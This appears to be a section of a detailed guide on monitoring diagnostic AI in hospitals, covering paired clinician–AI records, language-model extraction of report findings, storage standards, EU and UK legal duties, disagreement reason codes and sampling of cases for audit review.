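| Display* | AI result appeared on screen | 10:03:03 |
| Display* | Reader opened heat map | 10:03:09 |
| Final conclusion* | Pneumothorax absent; pointer to signed report | 10:06:30 |
| Feedback | "Line at top of right lung is probably a skin fold" | 10:06:45 |
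| Outcomes | CT scan: small right pneumothorax | 15 October, 16:40 |

The signed report and the AI's output are both negative for pneumothorax. An audit that compared only those two would treat this X-ray as an agreed negative and probably never review it. The locked first answer shows that the radiologist had found the pneumothorax and dropped that finding within four minutes of seeing the AI's result. The score of 0.41 shows that the AI came fairly close to flagging it.

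### Extracting findings from written reports

The radiologist in the fictional record entered a yes-or-no conclusion, but most clinicians write free text. Before software can compare a report with the AI's output, a person or program has to convert phrases such as "small apical pneumothorax, unchanged" into "pneumothorax: present".

The simplest method is a keyword search. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests finding reports that mention pneumothorax and discarding negative phrases such as "no pneumothorax". Synonyms complicate the search. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* reports a search for "embolism", "embolus", "emboli", "filling defect", "thrombus" and "thromboembolism", after which the investigators read every matching report. Reading the matches removes false hits, but it cannot find reports that describe a clot in words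 not on the list.

Language models handle varied wording better. The radiologist Walter Wiggins demonstrated how a private version of ChatGPT could extract findings for comparison with an AI's predictions, in a webinar that the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) wrote up in April 2024. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 kinds of abnormality. On 100 randomly chosen reports that radiologists had also labelled, the model scored 95.1% on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. A majority vote among three language models scored 96.0%. The radiologists judged only what the reports said, not whether they were right about the patients.

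A hospital should measure extraction errors separately for each finding it audits, because an average score can hide one badly defined finding. For most abnormalities, GPT-5.4 agreed closely with the dataset's existing labels, but for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) agreement fell to 79.4%. When radiologists reviewed 99 of the lymphadenopathy disagreements, they agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91. Apparently, any mention of small lymph nodes had counted as disease in some of the older labels.

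The instructions to the model also matter. Yamagishi and colleagues told it to count "possible" or "suspected" findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. A hospital that counted "possible pneumothorax" as absent would get a different set of disagreements from the same reports. Storing "uncertain" and "not mentioned" as separate answers would be safer, because an auditor could then see how much the disagreement rate depends on the rule. Reports the software could not read also need their own category. A content-safety filter blocked 12 of the reports Yamagishi and colleagues submitted.

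Older methods, such as text-matching rules, can still do well where reports follow a regular pattern. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, used software to read CT reports and extract the degree of coronary artery narrowing on a six-point scale. They measured agreement with radiologists using kappa, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best language model scored 0.974 and a set of text-matching rules scored 0.946. The model chose the wrong category for 110 of 1,077 vessels (10.2%), but 103 of those errors were only one step off. A one-step error affects a yes-or-no comparison only when it crosses the line between the two answers.

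### False disagreements

If software misreads the report for a case on which the clinician and the AI agreed, the case will appear as a false disagreement. Even a low error rate can produce many of these when real disagreements are uncommon. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 chest X-ray reports describe a pneumothorax and that the AI and the radiologist really differ on 300 cases. If the extraction software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, it will misread about 10 of the positive reports and 98 of the negative ones. If it is equally likely to misread disputed and undisputed cases, about 105 of those 108 errors will create false disagreements, and the other three will hide real ones. The auditor's list will contain about 400 disagreements, roughly a quarter of them false.

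The effect on the AI's apparent accuracy can be worse. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect AI reading 10,000 scans, of which 1,000 showed disease. They gave the labelling software a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly marked 900 of the 9,000 healthy scans as diseased. The AI correctly called those 900 negative, but the audit counted them as misses. The AI's measured sensitivity was therefore 1,000 out of 1,900, or about 53%. When a finding is rare, the labelling software's specificity matters more than its sensitivity.

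Most of the apparent conflicts may still be real. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues had 138 vessels with both a radiologist's label for the CT report and a later angiogram, a more reliable test in which a doctor injects dye into the arteries. The CT and angiogram results conflicted over serious narrowing in 42 vessels, and the language model had extracted the CT report correctly for 38 of them. But real conflicts were common in this group, at 30% of vessels. Where they are rare, a larger share of the apparent conflicts would be false.

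In the same study, the researchers measured the gap between the probabilities that the language model gave to its two most likely answers. A narrow gap was a useful warning that the model had misread the report, but it did little to predict whether the CT result conflicted with the angiogram. A hospital could therefore store this gap as a measure of extraction confidence and use it to choose which reports to reread, but shouldn't use it to guess which diagnoses are wrong.

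Someone should read the original report before sending a disagreement to an expert, because reading it takes much less time than re-examining a scan. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) likewise recommends that a clinician review any mismatch between a report and an AI's scores, because the report, the scores or the software comparing them could be wrong. Extraction errors can also hide real disagreements, so staff should read a random sample of reports from apparent agreements too. The record should include the version of the extraction software and the instructions it was given. Otherwise, a hospital that changes the language model it uses for extraction may see the disagreement rate jump and blame the diagnostic AI.

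### Storage standards

Existing standards cover much of this information, but no single one covers the whole paired record. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, includes a structured report, a file that stores findings and measurements as coded entries. IHE, an organisation that specifies how health software should apply such standards, describes how to store AI output in this way in *AI Results (AIR)* (2022). The specification covers findings such as "pneumothorax is present", measurements, locations, lesion outlines and heat maps. Locations are especially useful to an auditor because they show whether the AI and the clinician marked the same spot. The July 2022 revision of the specification was a trial version, so a hospital should check what its vendors support.

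Standards for the clinician's side of the record seem less settled. *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) lists a specification called AI Result Assessment for Imaging. A draft IHE proposal covers storing the user's validation of an AI result, and distinguishes a radiologist's explicit verdict on each finding from an implicit one that software infers by comparison. Coded reports would help even more, because hospitals would have much less need to extract findings from text if they adopted IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report (IDR)*, which describes a report whose conclusions software can read directly.

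That report format uses FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records between systems. FHIR's AuditEvent record type stores who did what and when. It suits events such as a radiologist opening a heat map, but scores and diagnoses belong in other record types. Noori and colleagues suggest linking MedLog records to AuditEvent and to FHIR's records for patients, clinicians and observations.

A national registry may collect less than a local audit needs. *Assess AI Ingest Specification Designed Document* (Bialecki, 2024) sets out what hospitals should send to Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's registry for monitoring AI. The registry accepts DICOM structured reports based on the IHE specification, but it accepts radiology reports only when their status is final. A hospital that locks first answers therefore has to keep them itself. It can do this in a simple table with one row per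 finding, using the examination number to link each row to the images, the AI output and the report.

### Sampling, retention and privacy

Noori and colleagues allow hospitals to log some cases in more detail than others. A hospital might keep full artifacts during a pilot or after an update, then keep them only for a random sample or for cases that look risky. This makes sense for bulky material, since they estimate that full logging could take gigabytes to terabytes a day. But the short fields in the fictional record would take only about two kilobytes a case, or less than half a gigabyte for 200,000 examinations a year, so a hospital can keep them for every case.

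A log that keeps only the cases that look risky will lose many of the cases that both the clinician and the AI called negative, which include any disease they both missed. The Vietnamese tetanus trial had a similar problem because its software created a record only when the model's estimated probability of severe disease passed 50%. Those records were enough to study false alarms, but they could not show which severe cases the AI missed.

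A hospital needs to keep records long enough for the correct diagnosis to become known. If the hospitals in the chest X-ray trial of Woznitza and colleagues had deleted their records after six months, they would have had no records to review for nearly half of the lung cancers that both the AI and the report had missed. UK breast screening invites women every three years, so a screening service needs to keep records for at least that long to find the cancers that appear between rounds. If a record only points to a file, the hospital also needs to check that the archive or the vendor hasn't deleted that file.

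Keeping records for longer increases the risk to privacy. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting MedLog records as strictly as patient records, with pseudonyms in place of names, access only for staff who need it and a log of who has viewed them. They also suggest keeping AI output in the patient's record and only a pointer to it in the MedLog record, so that less clinical information is held in two places. An audit of disagreements can't use fully anonymous records, because someone must be able to connect a case to a later biopsy. The hospital can keep the key that links pseudonyms to patients in a separate system.

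The records also contain sensitive information about clinicians, including how quickly they read, whether they opened the AI's evidence and how often they changed their minds. If radiologists expect managers to use this against them, some will enter cautious first answers or open every heat map just to look thorough. Noori and colleagues want clinicians to be well represented on the body that governs the log. Replacing readers' names with codes in routine audit reports would also help, as would agreeing in advance who may look up a name and why.

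### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for diagnostic AI, but these rules do not apply yet. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can change that period.

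In 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains all three articles. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so the logging duties for most diagnostic AI are due to begin on 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the medical device industry sought an exemption but did not get one, though some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the rules.

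That could still change. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Even if the duties begin as planned, complying with them will not give a hospital a paired record, because the Act requires logs of the AI system's operation, which need not include the clinician's first answer or the patient's eventual diagnosis.

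Great Britain already has a narrower rule. Since 1 October 2024, *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has required employers to include in their equipment inventory any software that directly assists staff in interpreting the results of a medical radiation exposure. For each product, the inventory must give the software company, brand name, current version, year of original installation and year the current version entered clinical use. The rule covers AI for X-rays and CT but not for MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests listing MRI and ultrasound AI as well.

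The inventory covers products rather than cases, and it gives only the year of each version, which is too coarse for an audit. If a vendor updates its AI in March and again in September, the entry will show only the latest version and the year. The inventory becomes much more useful if a department keeps the old entries and adds the date and time of every change, including changes to thresholds and scanner software.

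## Recording why the clinician and the AI disagreed

A paired record shows that a radiologist and an AI reached different conclusions, but the remedy depends on the reason. The hospital needs better scans if the image was blurred, whereas the vendor needs to know if the AI tends to miss certain findings. Hospitals often use a single reason-code field for two separate things, the clinician's reason at the time and the cause that an expert assigns later.

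Suppose a radiologist dismisses the AI's mark on a chest X-ray and records the reason as a rib shadow. An expert who reviews the case three months later may have a CT scan, the AI's raw score and the scanner settings, and may conclude that the mark was on a tumour. The expert should record this conclusion in a separate entry, because overwriting the original would erase the evidence of why the radiologist dismissed a tumour, and adding nothing would leave the audit counting a correct flag as a false alarm.

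Users also can't see some causes of a disagreement. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It fired for any relevant diagnosis on the patient's problem list, such as depression, rather than for the diagnosis at admission. A nurse could see that the alert didn't suit the patient, but probably couldn't tell which list had triggered it.

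### Feedback schemes in hospitals

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 AI tools it built. Radiologists review the output of four of them in a viewer with three buttons. "Accept" sends the result to the image archive, "rework" sends it to a specialist for correction, and "reject" discards it. Radiologists are probably more likely to click the buttons because each one does something useful for them. But the buttons record what the radiologist did with the result and give little information about why. For example, radiologists often reject results because the scan is noisy, so the number of rejections partly reflects scan quality.

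The explanations come from error tickets. Anyone who finds a fault can submit one, and IT staff then compare what the tool did with what it should have done, look for the root cause and tell the sender when they have fixed it. This works less well when the cause shows only across many cases. For example, a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed without producing a result, and each ticket seemed to describe a different problem. When staff pooled the failures in the 2024 annual review, they found that many came from the large images and thin slices that new photon-counting CT scanners often produce, so they stopped sending such images to the tool. Although these were crashes, the same difficulty applies to disagreements, so a hospital should allow reviewers to revise a cause once they have seen more cases.

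Users can also click by mistake. The Mayo team once noticed a surge in responses to a tool that measures body composition. One new user who wanted the results of a kidney-stone tool had been clicking on the wrong item in the list. The team could trace the surge because the system recorded who had clicked.

PACS-AI, an open-source platform for running imaging AI at six Canadian hospitals, collects more detail. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, list its feedback fields: agree or disagree, the corrected label, the reason for any uncertainty, a flag for poor image quality, and what the clinician did next. The corrected label is especially useful to an auditor, because it shows what the clinician thought the answer should have been. A negative rating also opens a fixed list of reasons. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal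 Heart Institute, clinicians gave 638 ratings, of which 140 were negative:

| Reason for the negative rating | Ratings |
|---|---|
| The AI overlooked something that mattered to the patient's care | 41 |
| The clinician disputed a measurement | 33 |
| The wording was confusing or too long | 24 |
| The AI used the wrong images or named the wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

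At least 38 of the 140 complaints were about wording or speed, so the clinicians who made them may have agreed with the AI's conclusion. The list has a category for findings the AI missed but not for findings it invented, so a false alarm would have to go under "other" or a heading that doesn't fit. Clinicians rated only 14.9% of the AI's reports. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than others, so the share of positive ratings, 78.1%, is not a measure of the AI's accuracy.

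In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that detects and grades cancer in prostate biopsies. They recommend recording the pathologist's reason for accepting the AI's result as well as for rejecting it. They would also record the scanner and staining conditions, whether the slide passed quality control, and whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's result. In their study, the AI's grade was too high on 47 of 109 cancerous slides and too low on five. If a pathologist adopted one of the inflated grades, the final report would show no disagreement, which is why acceptance also needs recording. Nobody has yet tried these fields in practice, and giving a reason for every acceptance would be tedious. A hospital that locks the pathologist's first diagnosis could ask for a reason only when the pathologist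 changes it.

### The Moscow mammography programme

If clinicians can only click "disagree", the record doesn't show why they disagreed. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, followed a commercial AI called Celsus in 112 Moscow medical facilities. Radiologists could click "I agree with the AI outputs" or "I disagree with the AI outputs", but had no field for a reason. Thirty-three volunteers gave 8,406 responses, agreeing 6,661 times (79.2%) and disagreeing 1,745 times (20.8%). The AI processed 593,261 examinations during the monitoring period, so the responses covered at most about 1.4% of them.

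The investigators forwarded the responses to the developer, which updated the AI several times. The update in the ninth month of monitoring added a category for fibrocystic changes, which are benign, and a classification based on the BI-RADS scale. Radiologists had asked for these features, which they could not have done by clicking "disagree". A later update added inverted nipples and skin thickening. In their account of the updates, Vasilev and colleagues do not link any of the 1,745 disagreements to a particular fix. The AI's accuracy on a set of 100 test mammograms improved considerably, but the developer had also enlarged the training data and redesigned parts of the model.

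The 20.8% alone can't show where the AI needs more training, although Vasilev and colleagues interpret it as pointing to such areas. The 1,745 clicks could include missed cancers, harmless calcifications marked as malignant, and incomplete analyses in which the AI had processed only some of the four images. The investigators found that the incomplete analyses had causes including badly configured mammography machines, technicians' settings, faults in the image archive and the developer's own errors, most of which more training would not fix.

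### A two-stage code list

The codes below apply to both the clinician's reason and the reviewer's cause, which are stored in separate fields. The clinician sees only the first six codes.

| Code | The clinician chooses it at the time if | The reviewer assigns it later if |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input | The image or data looks faulty or incomplete | The fault probably changed the AI's answer |
| Outside intended use | The case seems to be of a kind the product does not cover | The manufacturer's instructions exclude it |
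| Finding present but missed | The clinician sees a finding that the AI did not report | Later evidence confirms the finding |
| Normal structure misread | The AI, or the clinician's own first answer, seems to have mistaken something harmless for disease | Later evidence shows no disease at that spot |
| Clinical context unknown to the AI | The patient's history or an earlier test explains the appearance | That information settled the question and the AI did not receive it |
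| Borderline case | Either answer seems reasonable | Experts are divided, or a measurement falls close to the cut-off |
| Clinician error | Not offered | The clinician's answer was wrong and the AI's was right, or the clinician dropped a right answer |
| Extraction error | Not offered | Software misread the clinician's report |

Clinicians cannot report an error they have not noticed, and an extraction error happens after they have finished, so only the reviewer needs the last two codes. Six choices is still a lot for someone in a hurry, and the monitoring service FAMOS uses only three. A department could drop any codes that don't apply to its tool.

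Several codes may fit one case, so the reviewer should choose a main code and, if necessary, a second. "Extraction error" takes priority if correcting the report removes the disagreement, because nothing is then left to explain. "Outside intended use" should normally come before "finding present but missed", because the hospital can stop sending such cases to the AI. "Borderline case" needs a strict definition, or reviewers will use it to avoid criticising a colleague. An AI score close to the threshold isn't enough to make a case borderline, since an AI can give an obvious tumour such a score.

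Written definitions also help keep the codes consistent when the reviewer changes. In Moscow, an expert scored a random sample of the AI's results every month, and the average score fell in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the fall to a change of expert.

Three fictional cases show how the clinician's code and the reviewer's code can differ.

In one case, the AI marks a spot low in the right lung on a chest X-ray. The radiologist takes it for a nipple shadow and records the reason for disagreeing as "normal structure misread". Four months later, a CT scan shows a tumour in the same place, and the reviewer assigns the code "clinician error". If the hospital had kept only the radiologist's code, it would have counted a correct flag as a false alarm. With only the reviewer's code, it would not know that the radiologist had mistaken the tumour for a nipple shadow, a problem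 it could address by repeating doubtful X-rays with small metal markers on the nipples.

In another case, the AI reports bleeding on a head CT. The radiologist knows that the patient had a clot removed from a brain artery that morning. Dye from that procedure can look like blood, so the radiologist chooses "clinical context unknown to the AI". A scan the next day confirms that it was dye. The reviewer then finds that the manufacturer's instructions exclude scans taken soon after this procedure, and makes "outside intended use" the main code. The hospital can correct this with a rule that stops such scans from reaching the AI, so retraining it would be wasted effort.

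In the last case, the fictional pneumothorax record from the previous section, the radiologist dropped a correct first answer after seeing the AI's negative result. Software that prompts for a reason only when the final report differs from the AI's result would not do so here, because the two agree. If it also prompts whenever the first and final answers differ, the radiologist, who took the line on the X-ray for a skin fold, can choose "normal structure misread". After the CT scan confirms a pneumothorax, the reviewer records "finding present but missed" for the AI and adds "clinician error" for the changed answer.

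### How coded reasons go wrong

Hospitals have years of experience with coded reasons from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions and often asks for a reason when they override a warning. Many of the recorded reasons are useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million alerts that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode in two and a half years. For 37.7% of these, the entry was "no overridden reason selected", and for another 43.4% it was "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

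A clinician can make a good decision and still record a useless reason for it. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the Saudi overrides and judged about 79% of them appropriate. The useless reasons were more likely due to fatigue, since the software issued more than three alerts for every inpatient prescription. AI could cause the same problem. In the English chest X-ray trial, the AI and the report differed on about 30% of X-rays, so a radiologist who reads 100 in a session would have to explain about 30 differences. A hospital could ask for reasons only for disagreements about findings that affect treatment, plus a random sample of the rest.

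A plausible reason can be just as unhelpful. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care, the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9%. That entry can't show whether anyone did the monitoring. The investigators judged 158 of the overrides (about 32%) inappropriate. "Patient has already tolerated combination", at 15.7%, is a better reason because a reviewer can check it in the patient's record. Doctors chose "other" 98 times but explained why in only 18 of those cases.

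Sometimes the list of reasons has no option for saying that the software is wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors who overrode it could choose to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient, order a different dose, or select "other". Disagreement with the recommendation was a common theme in their 98 free-text comments, but the coded reasons alone would have suggested that most of the doctors were just postponing a decision.

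Without a common list, the number of codes also grows. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found 177 different override reasons at ten US sites. Clinicians used many of these to report that the alert was inaccurate, which is valuable if someone reads the report. They used others to defer to a colleague, who often couldn't see the entry. Colleagues who do see the reasons may not understand them. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes an entry form that was redesigned because pharmacists often found prescribers' reasons ambiguous.

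This research is better at showing what fails than at proving what works, but it suggests some sensible rules for AI disagreements:

- Do not preselect a reason, and leave out any option that only repeats the decision, such as "clinician disagrees".
- Word each option as an observation that a reviewer can check against the image or the patient's record.
- Offer "no reason given", so that a clinician without time to answer doesn't have to invent something. An honest gap is better than a false code.
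- Let software fill in what it already knows, such as the scanner model and the AI's version.
- Read the "other" entries regularly, and add a code if the same explanation keeps appearing.
- Tell clinicians what happened to the cases they reported, as the Mayo Clinic does with its error tickets.

A hospital can use the recorded codes to check whether the rules are working. If one radiologist gives the same reason for nearly every disagreement, they are probably choosing it out of habit.

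### Disagreements as evidence in court

Some radiologists worry that a recorded disagreement will help a patient's lawyer if the AI was right. Experiments with mock jurors partly support this worry. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about a brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the scenario did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

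Information about the AI's errors made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient in the case that both the radiologist and the AI had missed fell from a half to a third. A hospital that audits its disagreements can produce its own error rates, including how many of the AI's alerts are false. The audit could therefore help a radiologist who had good reason to doubt an alert.

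A locked first answer may also help. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment with 282 participants, run by many of the same researchers. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist concluded that there was none. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the alert. A locked answer would be evidence that the earlier reading took place. The experiment varied the number of readings but did not test whether a written reason makes a difference.

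Reading a short scenario is also very different from sitting through a trial, and most of this evidence is American. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some legal systems liability is decided by court-appointed experts, who may think differently from lay jurors.

Fear of being sued can distort the records even if few cases reach court. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named it as a source of stress. Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-juror studies, argues that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the AI because the consequences of disagreeing and being wrong are so serious, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. An audit would count a radiologist who went along with the AI for this reason as agreeing with it.

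Leaving out the reason would give a radiologist little protection. A lawyer could still find the disagreement by comparing the signed report with the AI's findings, which some hospitals keep permanently on the archived images, but the radiologist's explanation would be missing. The entry should be short and factual, such as "line continues beyond the edge of the lung, probably a skin fold", and should not speculate about blame. It would at least show that the radiologist considered the AI's result.

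The law may treat the cause a reviewer assigns to a disagreement differently from the reason the clinician gave. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects material that a hospital assembles for and reports to a registered patient safety organisation, but not the patient's medical record or other original records. State peer review laws can add protection, but their scope varies. England has no general privilege for clinical audit, and a court can usually order a hospital to disclose audit documents unless it created them mainly for litigation.

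A US hospital should assume that a court could see the clinician's reason and the locked first answer. The reviewer's findings may be protected if the hospital produces and stores them within its formal patient-safety process. Keeping the findings in a separate system, linked to the clinician's entries by a case number, makes that protection easier to defend. The hospital's lawyers should settle the arrangement before the first review, because moving an ordinary record into the protected system later does not make it confidential. Clinicians should also know from the start which of their entries a court could see.

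## Choosing which cases to review and deciding who was right

Hospitals need two kinds of review. In a same-day check, reviewers look for the few disagreements that suggest a patient has gone home with a dangerous condition. In a periodic audit, they examine a broader set of cases, including undisputed ones, to learn where the AI and the clinicians go wrong. The audit can't replace the same-day check, because a reviewer who finds a missed brain bleed three months after the scan is probably too late to help the patient.

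### Same-day checks

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a same-day check in a health system that used the commercial AI Aidoc on urgent CT scans of adults. Aidoc looked for bleeding in the brain, pulmonary embolism and fractures of the neck. Language-processing software compared each report with the AI's result and flagged the scan if it met three conditions:

- The radiologist's report was negative.
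- The AI gave a high probability that the finding was present.
- The radiologist had not viewed the AI's output.

The last condition picks out accidental disagreements, in which the radiologist never opened the AI's mark and may not have known about the warning, rather than looking at it and deciding to reject it. When a scan met all three conditions, the software emailed the hospital's quality team. If a second review confirmed that the radiologist had missed something, staff added a correction to the report and documented that they had passed on the finding.

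The system ran from March 2020 to September 2022 and covered 111,674 scans. The AI prioritised 12,412 of them as positive, and 46 met all three conditions. The second review confirmed a missed diagnosis in 26 of the 46 (57%). In 85% of these cases, staff had corrected the report and documented the communication within 24 hours of the original signature. The quality team had fewer than two scans a month to review, so a hospital with the necessary software could handle the workload of a check like this.

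The workload was small because the conditions were narrow and, most importantly, excluded every finding that the AI missed. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reports on 3,137 scans that showed pulmonary embolism, of which the AI alone identified 3% and the radiologist alone 12.5%. A check like Cross-Check could flag only scans in the 3%. The scans that only the radiologist identified don't need a same-day correction, because the report is already right, but the periodic audit needs them because they show what the AI misses. Neither group includes scans where both the AI and the radiologist missed a clot.

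Cross-Check also leaves out scans on which the radiologist viewed a correct alert and wrongly dismissed it. A hospital could include them by dropping the third condition, but it would have many more scans to review. In the pulmonary embolism study described earlier, radiologists disagreed with about 16% of the AI's positive results. At that rate, the 12,412 positive scans would have produced about 2,000 reviews, or roughly 65 a month, instead of 46. The extra work may be worthwhile for brain bleeds, which can kill within hours, but probably not for every finding the AI can mark.

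The workload grows quickly under looser conditions, as a study of chest X-rays shows. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) tested software that compared 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with their signed reports. The software flagged 5,289 X-rays (21.1%) on which the AI had marked a potentially serious finding that the report did not mention. A radiologist employed by the vendor dismissed all but 47, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 of those as relevant misses: 25 nodules or masses, six small pneumothoraces and four consolidations (areas where fluid or other material has filled the lung).

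The vendor's radiologist reviewed the 5,289 X-rays that yielded the 35 misses in under five hours, at about three seconds each. Most of the flags were obviously wrong or unimportant. Reviewing this quickly risks dismissing real misses, and nobody rechecked the 5,242 dismissed cases, so the true number could be higher than 35. A hospital that uses this method should have a second reviewer check a random sample of the dismissed cases.

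Some disagreements can wait a few days but not until a quarterly audit. In the English chest X-ray trial, Woznitza and colleagues found 53 lung cancers in patients whose X-ray was abnormal according to the AI but normal according to the report. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for patients whose X-ray was abnormal according to both. A weekly review of possible nodules that only the AI had marked might have shortened some of those delays.

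### Sampling disagreements

Reviewers start the periodic audit by dividing the period's cases into four groups, one for each combination of AI and clinician conclusions. They can examine every case in a small group and a random sample of a large one. Software should select the sample, because people tend to pick interesting or memorable cases. Reviewers also need to record what share of each group they reviewed, since the error estimates depend on it.

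Auditors can review a larger share of the more serious disagreements. The investigators in the English trial had 28,261 X-rays with a disagreement, too many to review in full. They reviewed every disagreement over findings that might be dangerous or indicate cancer, such as pneumothorax and nodules. For disagreements unlikely to involve cancer, they reviewed at most 1,000 each for enlarged hearts and blunted costophrenic angles (a possible sign of fluid around the lung), and at most 20% each for pleural effusion and fibrosis. This left 1,756 X-rays unreviewed.

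Unreviewed cases must be reported separately in the results. According to the trial's summary, experts found something to act on in 6,750 X-rays, or 23.9% of the disagreements. But the experts' recommendations, which the paper lists by type, add up to 4,994. The difference of 1,756 is exactly the number of X-rays that went unreviewed, so the larger figure appears to count all of them as needing action. Among the X-rays that experts reviewed, 18.8% needed action.

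A cap can also distort the sample if reviewers stop when they reach it. The first 1,000 disagreements over enlarged hearts may all come from the first few months, before a software update or a new scanner. Drawing 1,000 at random from the whole period avoids this.

### Sampling agreed cases

Laboratories that screen cervical smears have long rechecked cases that nobody disputes. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2021) requires them to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that each technologist calls negative. The selection is random, but it must include patients at increased risk of cervical cancer. The equivalent for diagnostic AI is to recheck a random sample of the cases that the clinician and the AI both called negative, and to add cases more likely to contain an error.

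Rechecking works only if the second reader notices mistakes, and in cytology second readers have often missed them. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* puts the sensitivity of rescreening at 30% when any atypical cells count as abnormal, and at 0% for more severe categories. Laboratories that relied on rescreening usually reported a screening sensitivity well above 95%, while large blinded studies found it was around 80%. A likely reason rescreeners miss mistakes is that they expect to find nothing in slides already labelled negative.

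One remedy is to give the second reader some abnormal cases. Some laboratories in Canada and the UK prescreen slides, with a reader checking them before the main screening, while normal and abnormal slides are still mixed. The laboratory can then measure how many of the abnormal slides the prescreener detects. Laboratories in Wales gave a rapid second look to every smear reported as negative or inadequate, a practice later standardised across the country. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, reports that at least two laboratories mixed in known positive slides to test whether reviewers would find them. It also reports that a 60-second look at every slide prevented as many false negatives as a normal-speed recheck of 10% of them.

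A radiology department can give reviewers a mix of agreed negatives, disputed cases and a few old scans with an easily overlooked finding that a later test confirmed. If reviewers find only half of these known positives, they have probably missed many errors among the agreed negatives too. For a single finding such as pneumothorax, a quick look at many X-rays may also be a better use of reviewers' time than a slow look at a few.

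A purely random sample will still contain few shared misses, because they are rare. The English trial had only 33 such lung cancers, against about 65,000 X-rays on which the AI and the report agreed, or about one per 2,000. A random sample of 200 of those X-rays would have had about a one in ten chance of including at least one. The department should still take a random sample, since no other method can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for, but it should spend some of its review time on cases more likely to be shared misses.

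### Finding likely shared errors

The easiest place to look for missed cases is among agreed negatives that scored just below the AI's threshold. These are more likely to be missed pneumothoraces than those that scored close to zero, and finding them takes no extra work if the paired record includes raw scores. This method will not find the pneumothoraces that the AI scored close to zero, and those may be the most important failures.

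Later diagnoses can reveal missed disease. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) linked Poland's cervical screening database to its national cancer registry. Among about three million smears from 2010 to 2013, it found 613 that the laboratory had called negative in women who were diagnosed with cervical cancer within 42 months. A hospital could check its AI the same way, using cancer registries for lung nodules and return visits or chest drains for pneumothorax. The method is slow, and some of the disease will have developed after the scan, so a later diagnosis is a reason to look at the scan again rather than proof of a miss.

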